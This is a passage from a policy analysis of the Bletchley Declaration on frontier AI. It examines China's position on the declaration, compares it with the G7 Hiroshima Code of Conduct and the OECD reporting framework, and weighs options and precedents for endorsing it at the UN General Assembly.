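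China is on record as agreeing to the declaration's description of the risks and its general promise to cooperate, but not to the one arrangement made at Bletchley Park under which governments would have examined models.

### What "China signed" can mean

People who say China signed the Declaration may mean that it accepted the wording, the summit as a place to discuss frontier AI, or the text as a standard for other countries. The evidence from China's later conduct is different for each of these claims.

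The wording is the easiest to confirm, because China has said similar things before and since. In July 2023, four months before the summit, its UN ambassador told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this statement, along with Xi's call in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, was collecting encouraging statements, so the memo is not a balanced sample of Chinese policy. But these quotations come from the top of the government and are hard to dismiss.

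Xi was speaking at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's annual AI event. The host's summary of the meeting, published in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), is probably the best recent guide to what China would accept in an international text. A chair's statement is normally the host's own account, so it shows China's position more reliably than that of its guests. Here is how it compares with the two texts of 2023:

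| Subject | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | China's Initiative, October 2023 | Shanghai chair's statement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible source of catastrophic harm | AI must always remain under human control | AI must always remain under human control |
| Frontier models | The main subject | Absent | Leading companies should deploy them safely |
| Severity of the risks | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Unpredictable risks" | "Systemic risks" and threats to critical infrastructure |
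| Equal rights to develop AI | Absent | For all countries, whatever their size or social system | "Equal rights, opportunities and rules" |
| Open-source AI | Absent | Supported | Supported, "in a responsible manner" |
| Role of the UN | One of several existing forums | Discussions on a UN institution to govern AI | "Central role" in global governance |

China's position on frontier AI has moved closer to the Declaration since 2023. The Initiative had nothing specific on frontier models, while the chair's statement calls on the world's leading AI companies to develop their models "with prudence" and fit them with guardrails. This is close to the Declaration's clause on the special responsibility of developers. But the statement still does not use the word "catastrophic", and most of its fifteen points deal with other subjects, such as innovation, data, energy and trade.

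This convergence makes it unlikely that China would object to the Declaration's account of the risks today. It doesn't prove that the Declaration changed Chinese thinking, because China was talking about human control before the summit, and much of the convergence may reflect what the models can now do.

### China's own forums

China accepted the summit as a forum in 2023 and took part in at least some of what followed. RTHK (2025) reported that China signed the final statement of the February 2025 Paris summit and that the United States and Britain did not. In one clause of that statement, the participants commended the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

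Taking part may also have had effects inside China. The Carnegie Endowment traced the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that is China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie concluded that inviting senior figures from China's AI community to events such as Bletchley had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern there. No one has shown that the Declaration's text had as large an effect.

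At the same time, China was promoting another forum, the United Nations. In its Initiative it supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. In a joint statement in May 2024, China and France spoke of building on work at the UN, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). China's global action plan of July 2025, in the translation by Sinocism (2025), presents cooperation on AI as a way to fulfil the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, both adopted by the General Assembly in 2024. In September 2026 the foreign ministry repeated that the UN should have the main role, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026).

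China has also set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The Declaration now also has 29 countries, but this is a coincidence. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as independent and outside the UN system. Russia, Pakistan and Ethiopia are among the founders, as are Indonesia and Brazil, which are also parties to the Declaration.

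WAICO's relationship to the UN is ambiguous. Guterres attended the signing, and the chair's statement commits WAICO to the principles of the UN Charter and opens it to all countries. But Brookings sees an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. WAICO's stated purpose is to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, particularly by helping developing countries build and use the technology, so it would not necessarily compete with a UN text on frontier risks. But it does give China a place to focus its diplomatic effort where Britain and the United States have no head start.

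### Does Beijing still cite the Declaration?

Chinese officials do not seem to quote the Declaration to other countries or even ask more of them to join. They would presumably do at least one of these if China regarded it as a standard for others.

The clearest Chinese reference to the Declaration since 2023 comes from Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, who spoke on the fringes of the Paris summit in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that she was asked how the Chinese see the risks of AI. She mentioned the Initiative, then said that China had "also signed the Bletchley Declaration", and went on to a UN resolution on capacity-building that China had led. She used the Declaration as proof of China's good faith and did not suggest that other governments had failed to live up to it.

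Global Times used it similarly in May 2024, ending an article on AI cooperation with France by noting that China had signed the text along with more than 20 other countries.

Singer (2024) makes a stronger claim in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, writing that China's leaders "now repeatedly praise Bletchley's positive role in international AI governance". Singer follows Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment and may well have particular speeches in mind, but he quotes none. Praise for Bletchley's "role" could also refer to the summit rather than the Declaration, as it does in the Paris statement.

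More recent official statements leave out the Bletchley Declaration. The Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025), sent to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, opens with the text of the Initiative. The foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, listed the Initiative, the action plan and the Shanghai conference when he described China's record in July 2026. The Shanghai chair's statement supports the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel and calls for countries to keep implementing the capacity-building resolution, but it doesn't mention Bletchley.

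China has not disowned the Declaration, though staying silent is easy for any government. China clearly prefers to be known for texts it wrote or led. A sponsor at the UN in New York could expect Chinese diplomats to acknowledge that China once accepted the Declaration, but not to campaign for it.

### Would China support it again?

China would arguably accept the Declaration's wording again. Governments dislike contradicting themselves in public, and if China refused, it would have to explain why it was rejecting words it accepted in 2023. Its leaders have since made stronger statements about loss of control. The Declaration also leaves each country free to set policy according to "national circumstances", which fits the call in China's Global AI Governance Initiative for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

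The declaration was also a rare agreement between the two main AI powers, China and the United States. According to Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, it was the first international agreement both had signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that the two could cooperate on particular risks without being on good terms, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done on nuclear non-proliferation. Drexel was doubtful, saying American diplomats often complain that China puts its wider rivalry with the United States ahead of common interests such as climate change. If he is right, China's vote would depend less on the text than on its relations with Washington at the time.

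One objection is that China was invited as a guest and did not write the text. Britain ran the process and had still not settled China's role in September, so China probably had little time to shape the wording. It may have had some influence through diplomatic channels, but no public record shows how much. A country that accepts a host's draft in order to attend a meeting has less reason to defend that draft later. Drexel suggested that taking part in safety discussions might help China by buying it time to develop its own AI.

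A partial answer to this is that China didn't have to agree. It could have had its platform by attending and giving Wu's speech, without joining the list of parties. If China saw the testing statement and turned it down, its agreement to the Declaration means more, because it was choosing between texts. The ministry declined to comment on whether that happened.

Another objection is that Beijing prefers texts that originate in the UN. Its statements support this, as does its dislike of what the Initiative calls "exclusive groups". In November 2026 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily attacked a new declaration on supply chains by the United States and nine partners. Its article, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, argued that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". Britain's guest list for Bletchley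 Park could attract the same complaint, even though China was on it.

But China does not apply this principle strictly. It wrote the Initiative by itself and founded WAICO outside the UN, so where a text originates can't be decisive. Whether China takes part and has a real say seems to matter more. A General Assembly resolution would include every country, but it would give them a real say only if they could influence the wording.

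The objection about priorities is harder to answer. China wants AI governance to address development and equal access at least as much as safety. In the Initiative it condemns "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which in practice means American chip controls. Many governments share at least its interest in development. Brookings reports that in the consultations before the UN's 2026 dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

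Defenders of the Declaration can reply that it already addresses development. In the text published by the UK government, the parties welcome efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation". They also note the importance of bridging the digital divide and welcome policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and narrow the development gap. China could therefore vote for the Declaration without appearing to abandon the developing countries it claims to speak for.

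The Declaration's passage on capacity-building answers the charge that it ignores poorer countries, but is weaker as a reason for them to want it. The parties only welcome capacity-building policies and offer no money, computing power or access to models. They also don't mention export controls, which is presumably one reason the United States could agree. China already has a General Assembly resolution devoted to capacity-building, so it doesn't need a British text to make the case for it.

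Adoption by consensus, though, would only require China not to object. Its record since 2023 makes that plausible if the sponsors offer the Declaration unchanged. If they open it to amendment, China would have good reason to ask for language on equal access and against trade restrictions, and the United States would have equally good reason to refuse.

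## Bletchley compared with the G7's Hiroshima texts

Anyone who takes the Bletchley Declaration to the United Nations will be passing over the G7's two Hiroshima texts, which contain much more practical detail. All seven G7 governments agreed to the Declaration two days after publishing those texts, so they evidently saw no conflict between the documents.

### What the G7 asks of developers

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023 to discuss the opportunities and risks of generative AI. Five months later they welcomed the two resulting documents, the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, in a joint statement (G7, 2023). The Principles list 11 points, and the Code sets out 11 actions that build on them in more detail.

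Both texts are for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Most of these are companies, although universities and public bodies may endorse the Code too. Following it is voluntary, and governments appear in it mainly as the ones making requests. (The word "must" occurs only once, in a reminder to states about their obligations under human rights law.)

Four subjects in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* bear most directly on frontier AI:

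- Testing: developers should test a system at several points, particularly before release, using independent outsiders as well as their own staff. The dangers to look for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.
- Incidents: after release, developers should watch for misuse and security flaws and keep records of what people report. They should share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other developers, governments and researchers.
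- Security: developers should protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run a copy. The measures include limiting access and detecting threats from insiders.
- Disclosure: developers should publish a report on every significant new release. It should cover the model's limitations, the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

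The other actions deal with matters such as watermarks, technical standards, personal data and using AI against climate change.

The Code also hedges, but in different places from the Declaration. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear 14 times in the Code and five times in the Declaration, though the Code is only about twice as long. The G7 attached neither phrase to testing before release or to publishing the reports. Developers have more freedom over which dangers to look for and what to share with public authorities.

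The Declaration describes a graver danger than the Code does. The Code does not use the word "catastrophic" or mention loss of control. Its closest items concern models that copy themselves and chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city". A UN member that endorsed only the Code would be supporting more precautions than the Declaration contains, but a milder account of the danger.

### The reporting framework

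In the Code, the G7 governments committed to developing proposals for monitoring it. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies. The OECD tested a questionnaire on 20 organisations in 10 countries and opened the monitoring system to everyone in February 2025.

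Participating organisations answer structured questions based on the 11 actions, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. The first 17 organisations to report, in April 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea, but no Chinese organisation.

According to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the OECD's analysis of that round found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing. This is encouraging, but the finding is based on what the companies chose to report about themselves.

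The framework gives readers public statements in a common format, which they can compare with each other and with the companies' behaviour. The OECD does not describe any procedure for inspecting a model or verifying an answer, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not regard a listing as an endorsement or certification. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *News & Updates* therefore overstates the amount of checking when it calls the framework a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" by organisations that commit to the Code.

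Participation also grew slowly. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, still counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. CAIDP belongs to the process's community of partner organisations, but it has told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments will not be enough to protect human rights and has urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

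The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers newer technology such as AI agents. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to report, and asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the operator of the Paris metro and many small firms, but no Chinese AI developer.

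The OECD (2026) presents the change as an extension "beyond large model developers to the broader ecosystem". This is helpful for a UN audience because most countries have companies that use AI, but few have companies that build frontier models. It does little for frontier safety, though, because many reports from firms that use other people's models would reveal less about catastrophic risk than a few from leading laboratories.

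### The Friends Group

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the process. In October 2025 the group had 57 member countries plus the EU, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community*, 2025). By March 2026 the total was 66, the ministry reported (*Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

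The Declaration, with 29 countries and the EU, has a smaller following than the Friends Group. EU states account for much of the gap, because all 27 joined the Friends Group individually but only six are parties to the Declaration in their own name. Without EU states, the Friends Group had 30 countries in October 2025, compared with the Declaration's 23. Each had three African members, including Kenya and Nigeria. The Friends Group had many more members in South-East Asia, including Viet Nam, Thailand, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Brunei.

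Twenty-two of the 29 Bletchley countries were also on the October list. The other seven were China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines, Rwanda, Ukraine and Switzerland. Switzerland has since joined, and Brazil sent an observer to the March meeting. China is therefore the main reason to call Bletchley's membership broader. Bletchley brought rivals together, while the G7's larger group consists mostly of countries on good terms with it.

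Joining the Friends Group is also a smaller step than agreeing to a text. Members support "the spirit" of the process, and only those in the G7 had any part in writing the Code. The action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists workshops, seminars, training courses and studies of how the Code fits with other frameworks, all voluntary. No government promised to make its developers follow the Code. One of the few items on frontier risk is a workshop on risk modelling that SaferAI, a European non-profit, offered to hold.

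Developing countries mostly became involved in the Hiroshima process after its texts were finished. In the statement welcoming those texts, the G7 leaders told their ministers to consult governments and others in "developing and emerging economies" about what came next (G7, 2023). But most developing countries had no part in writing the Bletchley Declaration either, so they could object that a select group of countries wrote both sets of texts.

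### What happened at Évian

On 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD's launch, the G7's digital ministers met in Paris. In their declaration, the ministers commended the revised framework, called it "a key multi-stakeholder platform" and welcomed the Friends Group's growth among developing countries (G7, 2026).

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, less than three weeks later. As Brookings observed, none of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. A year earlier, at Kananaskis, Canada, they had planned to "leverage the outcomes" of the process to build trust in AI.

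The leaders were nonetheless interested in frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for a working session. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks of advanced models, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information about them. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

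Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, credits the G7 leaders with agreeing on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. But the passage comes from a call on protecting children online, and the leaders wanted the standards to measure the "impact on minors' safety". They did not extend the standards to biological weapons or loss of control.

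Governments may still support the Code despite the omission, since summit texts leave out many things that governments support, and the ministers' endorsement stands. But the main developers were present, and the leaders published nothing that linked them to the code of conduct written for those companies. A sponsor who offered the Code to the UN would have to explain this omission.

### The two side by side

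| | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima texts |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Britain led; the other parties' influence on the wording is not public | The G7 governments |
| Who has agreed to it | 29 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The G7; the 66 members of the Friends Group support its "spirit", without China |
| Whom it addresses | Mainly governments, with a special responsibility for developers | Organisations that develop advanced AI |
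| How specific it is | General intentions to study risks and keep talking | 11 actions, with named dangers and safety measures |
| Whether anyone checks | Nobody | The OECD publishes companies' own reports but does not certify them |

The texts differ most clearly in content on one of the earlier test acts, in which a developer releases a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities. Under the Declaration, the developer would probably argue that it restricted who could use the model instead. That excuse is much weaker under the Code, where restricting access would count as reducing a risk and testing is a separate request. Under the Code, the developer should have tested before release, with help from outsiders, and should have considered weapons, hacking and self-copying.

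A developer that skipped testing could still argue that its precautions were "commensurate to the risks", since the G7 applied that phrase to all 11 actions. But without tests it would struggle to show how large the risks were. The disclosure action also makes skipped tests easier to spot, because it asks developers to publish their evaluations and red-teaming results with each significant release. An outsider who found no such report, or one without test results, would have specific grounds for complaint.

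Nothing would then happen to the developer. It may never have endorsed the Code, and even if it has, the OECD has no power to punish it. Its home government would not be in breach either, because the G7 directed the Code at organisations. The Code helps people identify bad conduct by a company, which the Declaration hardly does, but both leave any action against that conduct to national law.

### The case for each

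The argument for endorsing the Hiroshima texts is that UN members would be approving measures that developers can carry out. Most governments cannot test a frontier model, so their promises to cooperate on testing mean little. A General Assembly resolution asking companies to test their models, protect the weights and publish the results would be directed at those able to do so, and would require nothing of most members. A government without its own laboratories could also ask any company selling AI in its market for the report that the Code recommends.

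Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, likewise see the G7 Code as offering "more concrete pathways" than the UN's broad initiatives. The reporting system already exists, so the UN would not have to build one. The Code's focus on companies need not disqualify it, since the G7 refers developers to the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

Against this, Alden and Chan list the usual complaints about rule-making by a small club: it excludes too many countries, encourages blocs to form and may lead those left out to set up their own organisations. They suggest that China's proposal for a world AI organisation can be seen as a counterpart to the G7. Bitter makes a similar point about Évian, where the G7 coordinated with the most powerful AI companies in a framework "that excludes China altogether". A code for frontier developers would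 miss some of the companies it most needs to reach if Chinese developers ignored it.

Bletchley's supporters can point out that both leading AI powers have accepted the Declaration but not the Hiroshima texts. The governments that signed it acknowledged that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. They have to acknowledge this before they will accept any rules, because a government that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to burden its companies. The Declaration is also short and makes few demands, so it would be easier for the UN's 193 members to approve without renegotiating it.

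Which text is better depends on the purpose of endorsing it. The Code is clearly better for changing what companies do, even with its weak monitoring, while the Declaration has the advantage in getting China and the United States to support the same words at the UN. But the Code could probably win a majority in the General Assembly without China, since about a third of the members already belong to the Friends Group. The case for the Declaration therefore depends heavily on how much China's support is worth.

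### Could one text point to the other?

UN members might not have to choose between the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's Hiroshima texts. The Declaration notes the relevance of cooperation, "where appropriate", on "common principles and codes of conduct". The G7 had just published its own principles and code of conduct, so its members probably had those in mind. The general wording let China agree without accepting the G7's texts.

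A resolution could endorse the Declaration, quote this clause, and invite developers to follow the Hiroshima Code as one way of putting it into practice. The Code would supply the detail on safety testing that the Declaration's clause on developers' responsibility leaves out, and the OECD's framework would give developers somewhere to report. A government that disliked the Code could still vote for the resolution, because the words "where appropriate" would let it stay out.

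There are small precedents in two summit texts. The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 acknowledges the Friends Group, though China was not a party to the declaration. China did sign the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, which lists "the G7 including the Hiroshima AI Process" among existing efforts, alongside the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the Council of Europe. So China can accept a mention, but recommending the Code to the world's developers would be a much bigger request.

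China might refuse because it prefers texts that originate in the UN and had no part in writing the Code. It also doesn't belong to the body that runs the reporting, so Chinese companies would be explaining their safety practices to an organisation in which their government has no vote.

The G7's language on democracy is another obstacle to universal agreement. The G7 mentions democracy or democratic values four times in the Code, and asks organisations not to develop AI that undermines them. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) describes the wider package as the first that "the democratic leaders of the G7" agreed on for AI. China accepted three references to human rights in the Bletchley Declaration, which does not mention democracy.

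Even without those words, the Code would still be a G7 document. At Évian the G7 leaders restated their opposition to any attempt to change the status quo across the Taiwan Strait by force and complained of "non-market policies and practices", a phrase Western governments often use about China. Chinese diplomats would not want to help make the same group's rules a world standard.

China does not necessarily object to what the Code asks for. It called for testing and risk assessment in its own Initiative, and it accepted AI principles that began at the OECD once the G20, of which China is a member, had adopted a version of them in 2019. Who wrote the Code seems to be a bigger problem for China than the safety measures, although Beijing might find requirements for independent testing and published red-teaming results hard to accept whoever proposed them.

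Sponsors could try to avoid the problem by naming several codes, including a Chinese one, but the United States might then object, and developers could choose the least demanding code. Alternatively, UN drafters could rewrite the Code's actions on testing, incidents, security and disclosure without the G7's name or the references to democracy. This would preserve most of what makes the Code useful, but 193 governments would have to negotiate a new text, which endorsing the Declaration was supposed to avoid. A sponsor who wants adoption by consensus would probably have to leave the clause on codes of conduct as general as it is now and let Japan and the Friends Group continue promoting the Code separately.

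## How the General Assembly could endorse the text and what that would add

A government that wanted every UN member to support the Bletchley Declaration could persuade other countries to join one at a time, ask the General Assembly to endorse the text as it stands, or ask the Assembly to adopt a resolution with the same content. None of these would be legally binding. Each would need different people to agree, and only the last would change the wording.

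### Joining one at a time

New Zealand is the only country that has joined since the summit. RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023) reported that it was not an original party because it had no representative at Bletchley Park. The headline's figure should be 28. Britain had listed New Zealand as a confirmed guest the day before the summit, so it presumably dropped out late.

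Joining the Declaration was simple and required no vote. Judith Collins, New Zealand's minister for science and technology, announced that her government was joining, and the UK government added a sentence to the Declaration's web page giving the date as 23 October 2024. According to the New Zealand government, the country had already signed a text from the Seoul summit that May, which suggests that it joined the Declaration partly to catch up.

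A country that joins in this way supports the whole text in its own name. This is the clearest sign of support a government can give, although it creates no legal duty. The drawback is that countries are joining slowly. Of the UN's 193 members, 29 have joined, and that number has grown by only one in three years. At that rate, the remaining 164 would take about 490 years to join.

An active campaign would be faster. Japan's Friends Group for the Hiroshima texts gained nine countries in about five months, though joining it is a smaller step. Britain has made no comparable public effort for the Declaration.

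Having governments join individually can widen support for the Declaration, but it is a poor way to get universal endorsement, because even a successful campaign would probably not persuade all of them. Russia had no delegation at the summit, and to join now it would have to ask Britain to add its name to a list that includes Ukraine. Any other government could also stay out indefinitely without giving a reason.

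### A resolution endorsing the text

The General Assembly can deal with all 193 members at once. The usual procedure would be:

1. A member state drafts a short resolution that cites the Declaration or attaches it as an annex. Any member can do this, including one that is not a party.
2. The sponsor looks for co-sponsors and negotiates the draft with other delegations in informal meetings.
3. The sponsor submits it to one of the Assembly's six main committees or directly to the full Assembly, which is where members took up the AI resolutions of 2024.
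4. The presiding officer asks whether members are willing to adopt it without a vote. If any member objects, they vote.

Under the UN Charter, an ordinary resolution needs a majority of the members present and voting. Important questions, which include recommendations on international peace and security, need two-thirds. Abstentions don't count as votes. If all 193 members voted for or against, a majority would be 97 and two-thirds would be 129, so the Declaration's 29 parties would need either 68 or 100 more votes. They could probably rely on the 21 EU countries that are covered only through the EU's own agreement, which would reduce those numbers to 47 and 79. (The EU itself has no vote in the Assembly.)

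A majority therefore looks achievable. Adoption by consensus is harder because a single member can insist on a vote, and Russia might. But Russia has no veto in the Assembly, and other members have outvoted it before. In September 2024 it tried to add a clause on non-interference in domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement that includes the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly decided by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. However, governments had spent months negotiating the Pact and wanted to protect it. They might not make the same effort for a British text from 2023.

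The value of a resolution would depend largely on its verb. "Endorses" would mean that members approve the Declaration's content, while "welcomes" might mean only that they are pleased other governments agreed to it. The Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so a sponsor who settled for that phrase to avoid a vote would gain almost nothing.

The resolution would be a recommendation whatever verb it used. Voting for it would not make a country a party to the Declaration, and the British list would stay at 29 countries unless others joined separately. International courts sometimes treat Assembly resolutions as evidence of what states accept as law, but this one would be of little use to a judge because the Declaration contains so many hedges.

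The General Assembly could endorse the Declaration without changing its wording, but parts of it would be out of date. The parties "look forward to meeting again in 2024" and promise to broaden their cooperation "with further countries", although every country would already be included. The word "today" in the definition of frontier AI is still ambiguous, but the sponsors could state in the resolution that it means the day someone applies the definition.

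### A resolution restating the content

The Assembly could instead write its own text on frontier AI and use the Declaration as a draft. The procedure, the majority needed and the legal effect would be the same as for an endorsement, but all 193 members could change the wording.

Some changes would be routine. The Assembly would drop the list of parties and the note that "countries" can include international organisations, which is there for the EU's sake. It would probably replace the references to AI Safety Summits with references to the UN's own Dialogue and Scientific Panel. It would no doubt also limit the text to non-military uses, as it did in its earlier AI resolutions, because the Declaration does not mention military use.

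The four promises that begin "we resolve" are harder to put into a resolution. The Assembly normally "calls upon" its members to act, so a government's promise about its own conduct would become a request from the Assembly. Drafters can avoid this by attaching a declaration written in the first person, as they did with the Global Digital Compact.

Members would fight over other changes. Developing countries would ask for more help with building capacity, and China could again raise equal access and export controls. Other governments might want to remove the word "catastrophic" or soften the "particularly strong responsibility" of frontier developers. Each of them would have some leverage in a negotiation that aims for consensus. A sponsor could also try to strengthen the hedged wording on action, but would have to do so while others were trying to weaken the text.

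In return, the excluded countries would get a real say, which would also suit China.

### The cyber norms of 2015

The Assembly has already made one small group's text on a new technology a reference point for every member. In 2013 it asked the Secretary-General to set up a group of governmental experts on the security of information and communications technologies. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database run by a UN research institute, the experts wrote that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts.

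The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* noted that the US government had been promoting several of the norms, and that much of the rest of the experts' report recycled older UN language. China and Russia agreed anyway. In December 2015 the General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, by consensus and without first renegotiating the norms. The resolution called on all member states "to be guided" by the experts' report.

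The Assembly's consensus resolution on the 11 norms is close to what supporters of the Declaration would want, and it has lasted in a limited way. The Assembly also asked for a new expert group to continue the work in 2016, which broke up in 2017 without agreeing on a report. States later reaffirmed the norms and cited the resolution. The original experts had claimed only that norms can reduce risks and let other countries assess what a state is doing. Governments still hack each other, so the reaffirmations don't show that states comply with the norms.

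The group was smaller than the one at Bletchley Park, but that did not prevent consensus. The Assembly's request for the report and Russia's help in writing it seem to have mattered more. The Assembly did not request the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain chose the guests and led the drafting, so uninvited members have less reason to treat the result as theirs.

### The Hague Code of 2002

The Hague Code of Conduct is a voluntary agreement to show restraint in developing and spreading ballistic missiles. Like the Declaration, it came from outside the UN. Countries subscribed to it at The Hague in November 2002, and its supporters later took it to the General Assembly. In *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2004), the Assembly welcomed the Code as "a practical step" against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and invited the remaining states to subscribe.

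Chile introduced the resolution on behalf of 114 co-sponsors, more than half the General Assembly's membership. In October 2004 the Assembly approved the draft in its disarmament committee by 137 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation Welcomed* (2004). In December the full Assembly adopted it by 161 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

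According to the UN's record of that meeting, the United States, Russia and China voted in favour, while Egypt and Iran voted against. Some delegations complained that the text had been negotiated outside the UN. Brazil, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, all now parties to the Bletchley Declaration, were among those that abstained. Their reasons may have varied, and missiles are a more sensitive subject than studying AI. Still, a sponsor should not assume that a country that accepted a declaration at a summit will vote for a similar text in the General Assembly.

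At the same meeting the Assembly adopted a resolution that Iran had first proposed in 1999, asking the Secretary-General and a panel of experts to examine missiles "within the United Nations". The vote was 119 to 4, with 60 abstentions and the United States among those against. So members who disliked the Hague Code had a competing UN process to support, and the Assembly approved both.

China has never subscribed to the Hague Code, despite voting to welcome it. By the end of 2005, 123 states had subscribed, which the UN General Assembly noted with satisfaction in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2005). Some might have joined without UN encouragement. India abstained in 2004 and subscribed in 2016, but its interests had changed a good deal in between. The UN still has no consensus on the Code. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 172 to 2, with 10 abstentions,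 according to its *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2024).

A sponsor of the Declaration could realistically hope for a similar result, with a large majority, a few opponents and a repeat vote every year or two. But a vote to welcome a text commits a government to very little, and China's record on the Hague Code shows how little may follow. China has at least already endorsed the Declaration.

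(A large majority can also leave out the countries that matter most. At the same meeting in 2004, the Assembly invited states to join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines by 157 votes to none. The United States, Russia, China and India all abstained. For frontier AI, an endorsement without the United States and China would cover few of the leading developers.)

### The OECD principles of 2019

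The OECD's AI Principles gained support beyond its mostly rich member countries within weeks of their adoption in May 2019. In June, ministers from the G20, which includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, agreed to "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD's text, with very little changed apart from the name. The G20 leaders then welcomed them.

China had no vote at the OECD, but as a member of the G20 it could accept the OECD's AI principles there as the G20's own, without having to endorse the OECD's work. This favours having the Assembly restate the Declaration rather than endorse it. Members who would object to approving a British document might accept many of the same sentences under the Assembly's name.

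But the G20 then had 19 countries and the EU, and its members were used to negotiating economic matters together. The principles also dealt with widely accepted ideas such as fairness, transparency and accountability. They did not include the Declaration's claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, which a UN drafting group would find hardest to keep.

### What the Assembly has already agreed on AI

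Endorsement would be pointless if the UN had already adopted the same content. Since the Bletchley summit, the Assembly has adopted four texts on AI governance, all without a vote.

The United States led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, in March 2024, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems for sustainable development. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The Assembly encouraged countries to promote ways to identify and test for risks before anyone deploys an AI system, and ways for users to report problems afterwards. It also encouraged companies to obey the law and follow the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

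China led the second resolution, in July 2024, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it in turn. It deals with helping developing countries obtain and use the technology, and contains little on safety.

The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024. In it, governments agreed on the need "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology" and committed to creating a Scientific Panel and a regular Dialogue on AI governance. The Panel quotes the passage on risks and oversight in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

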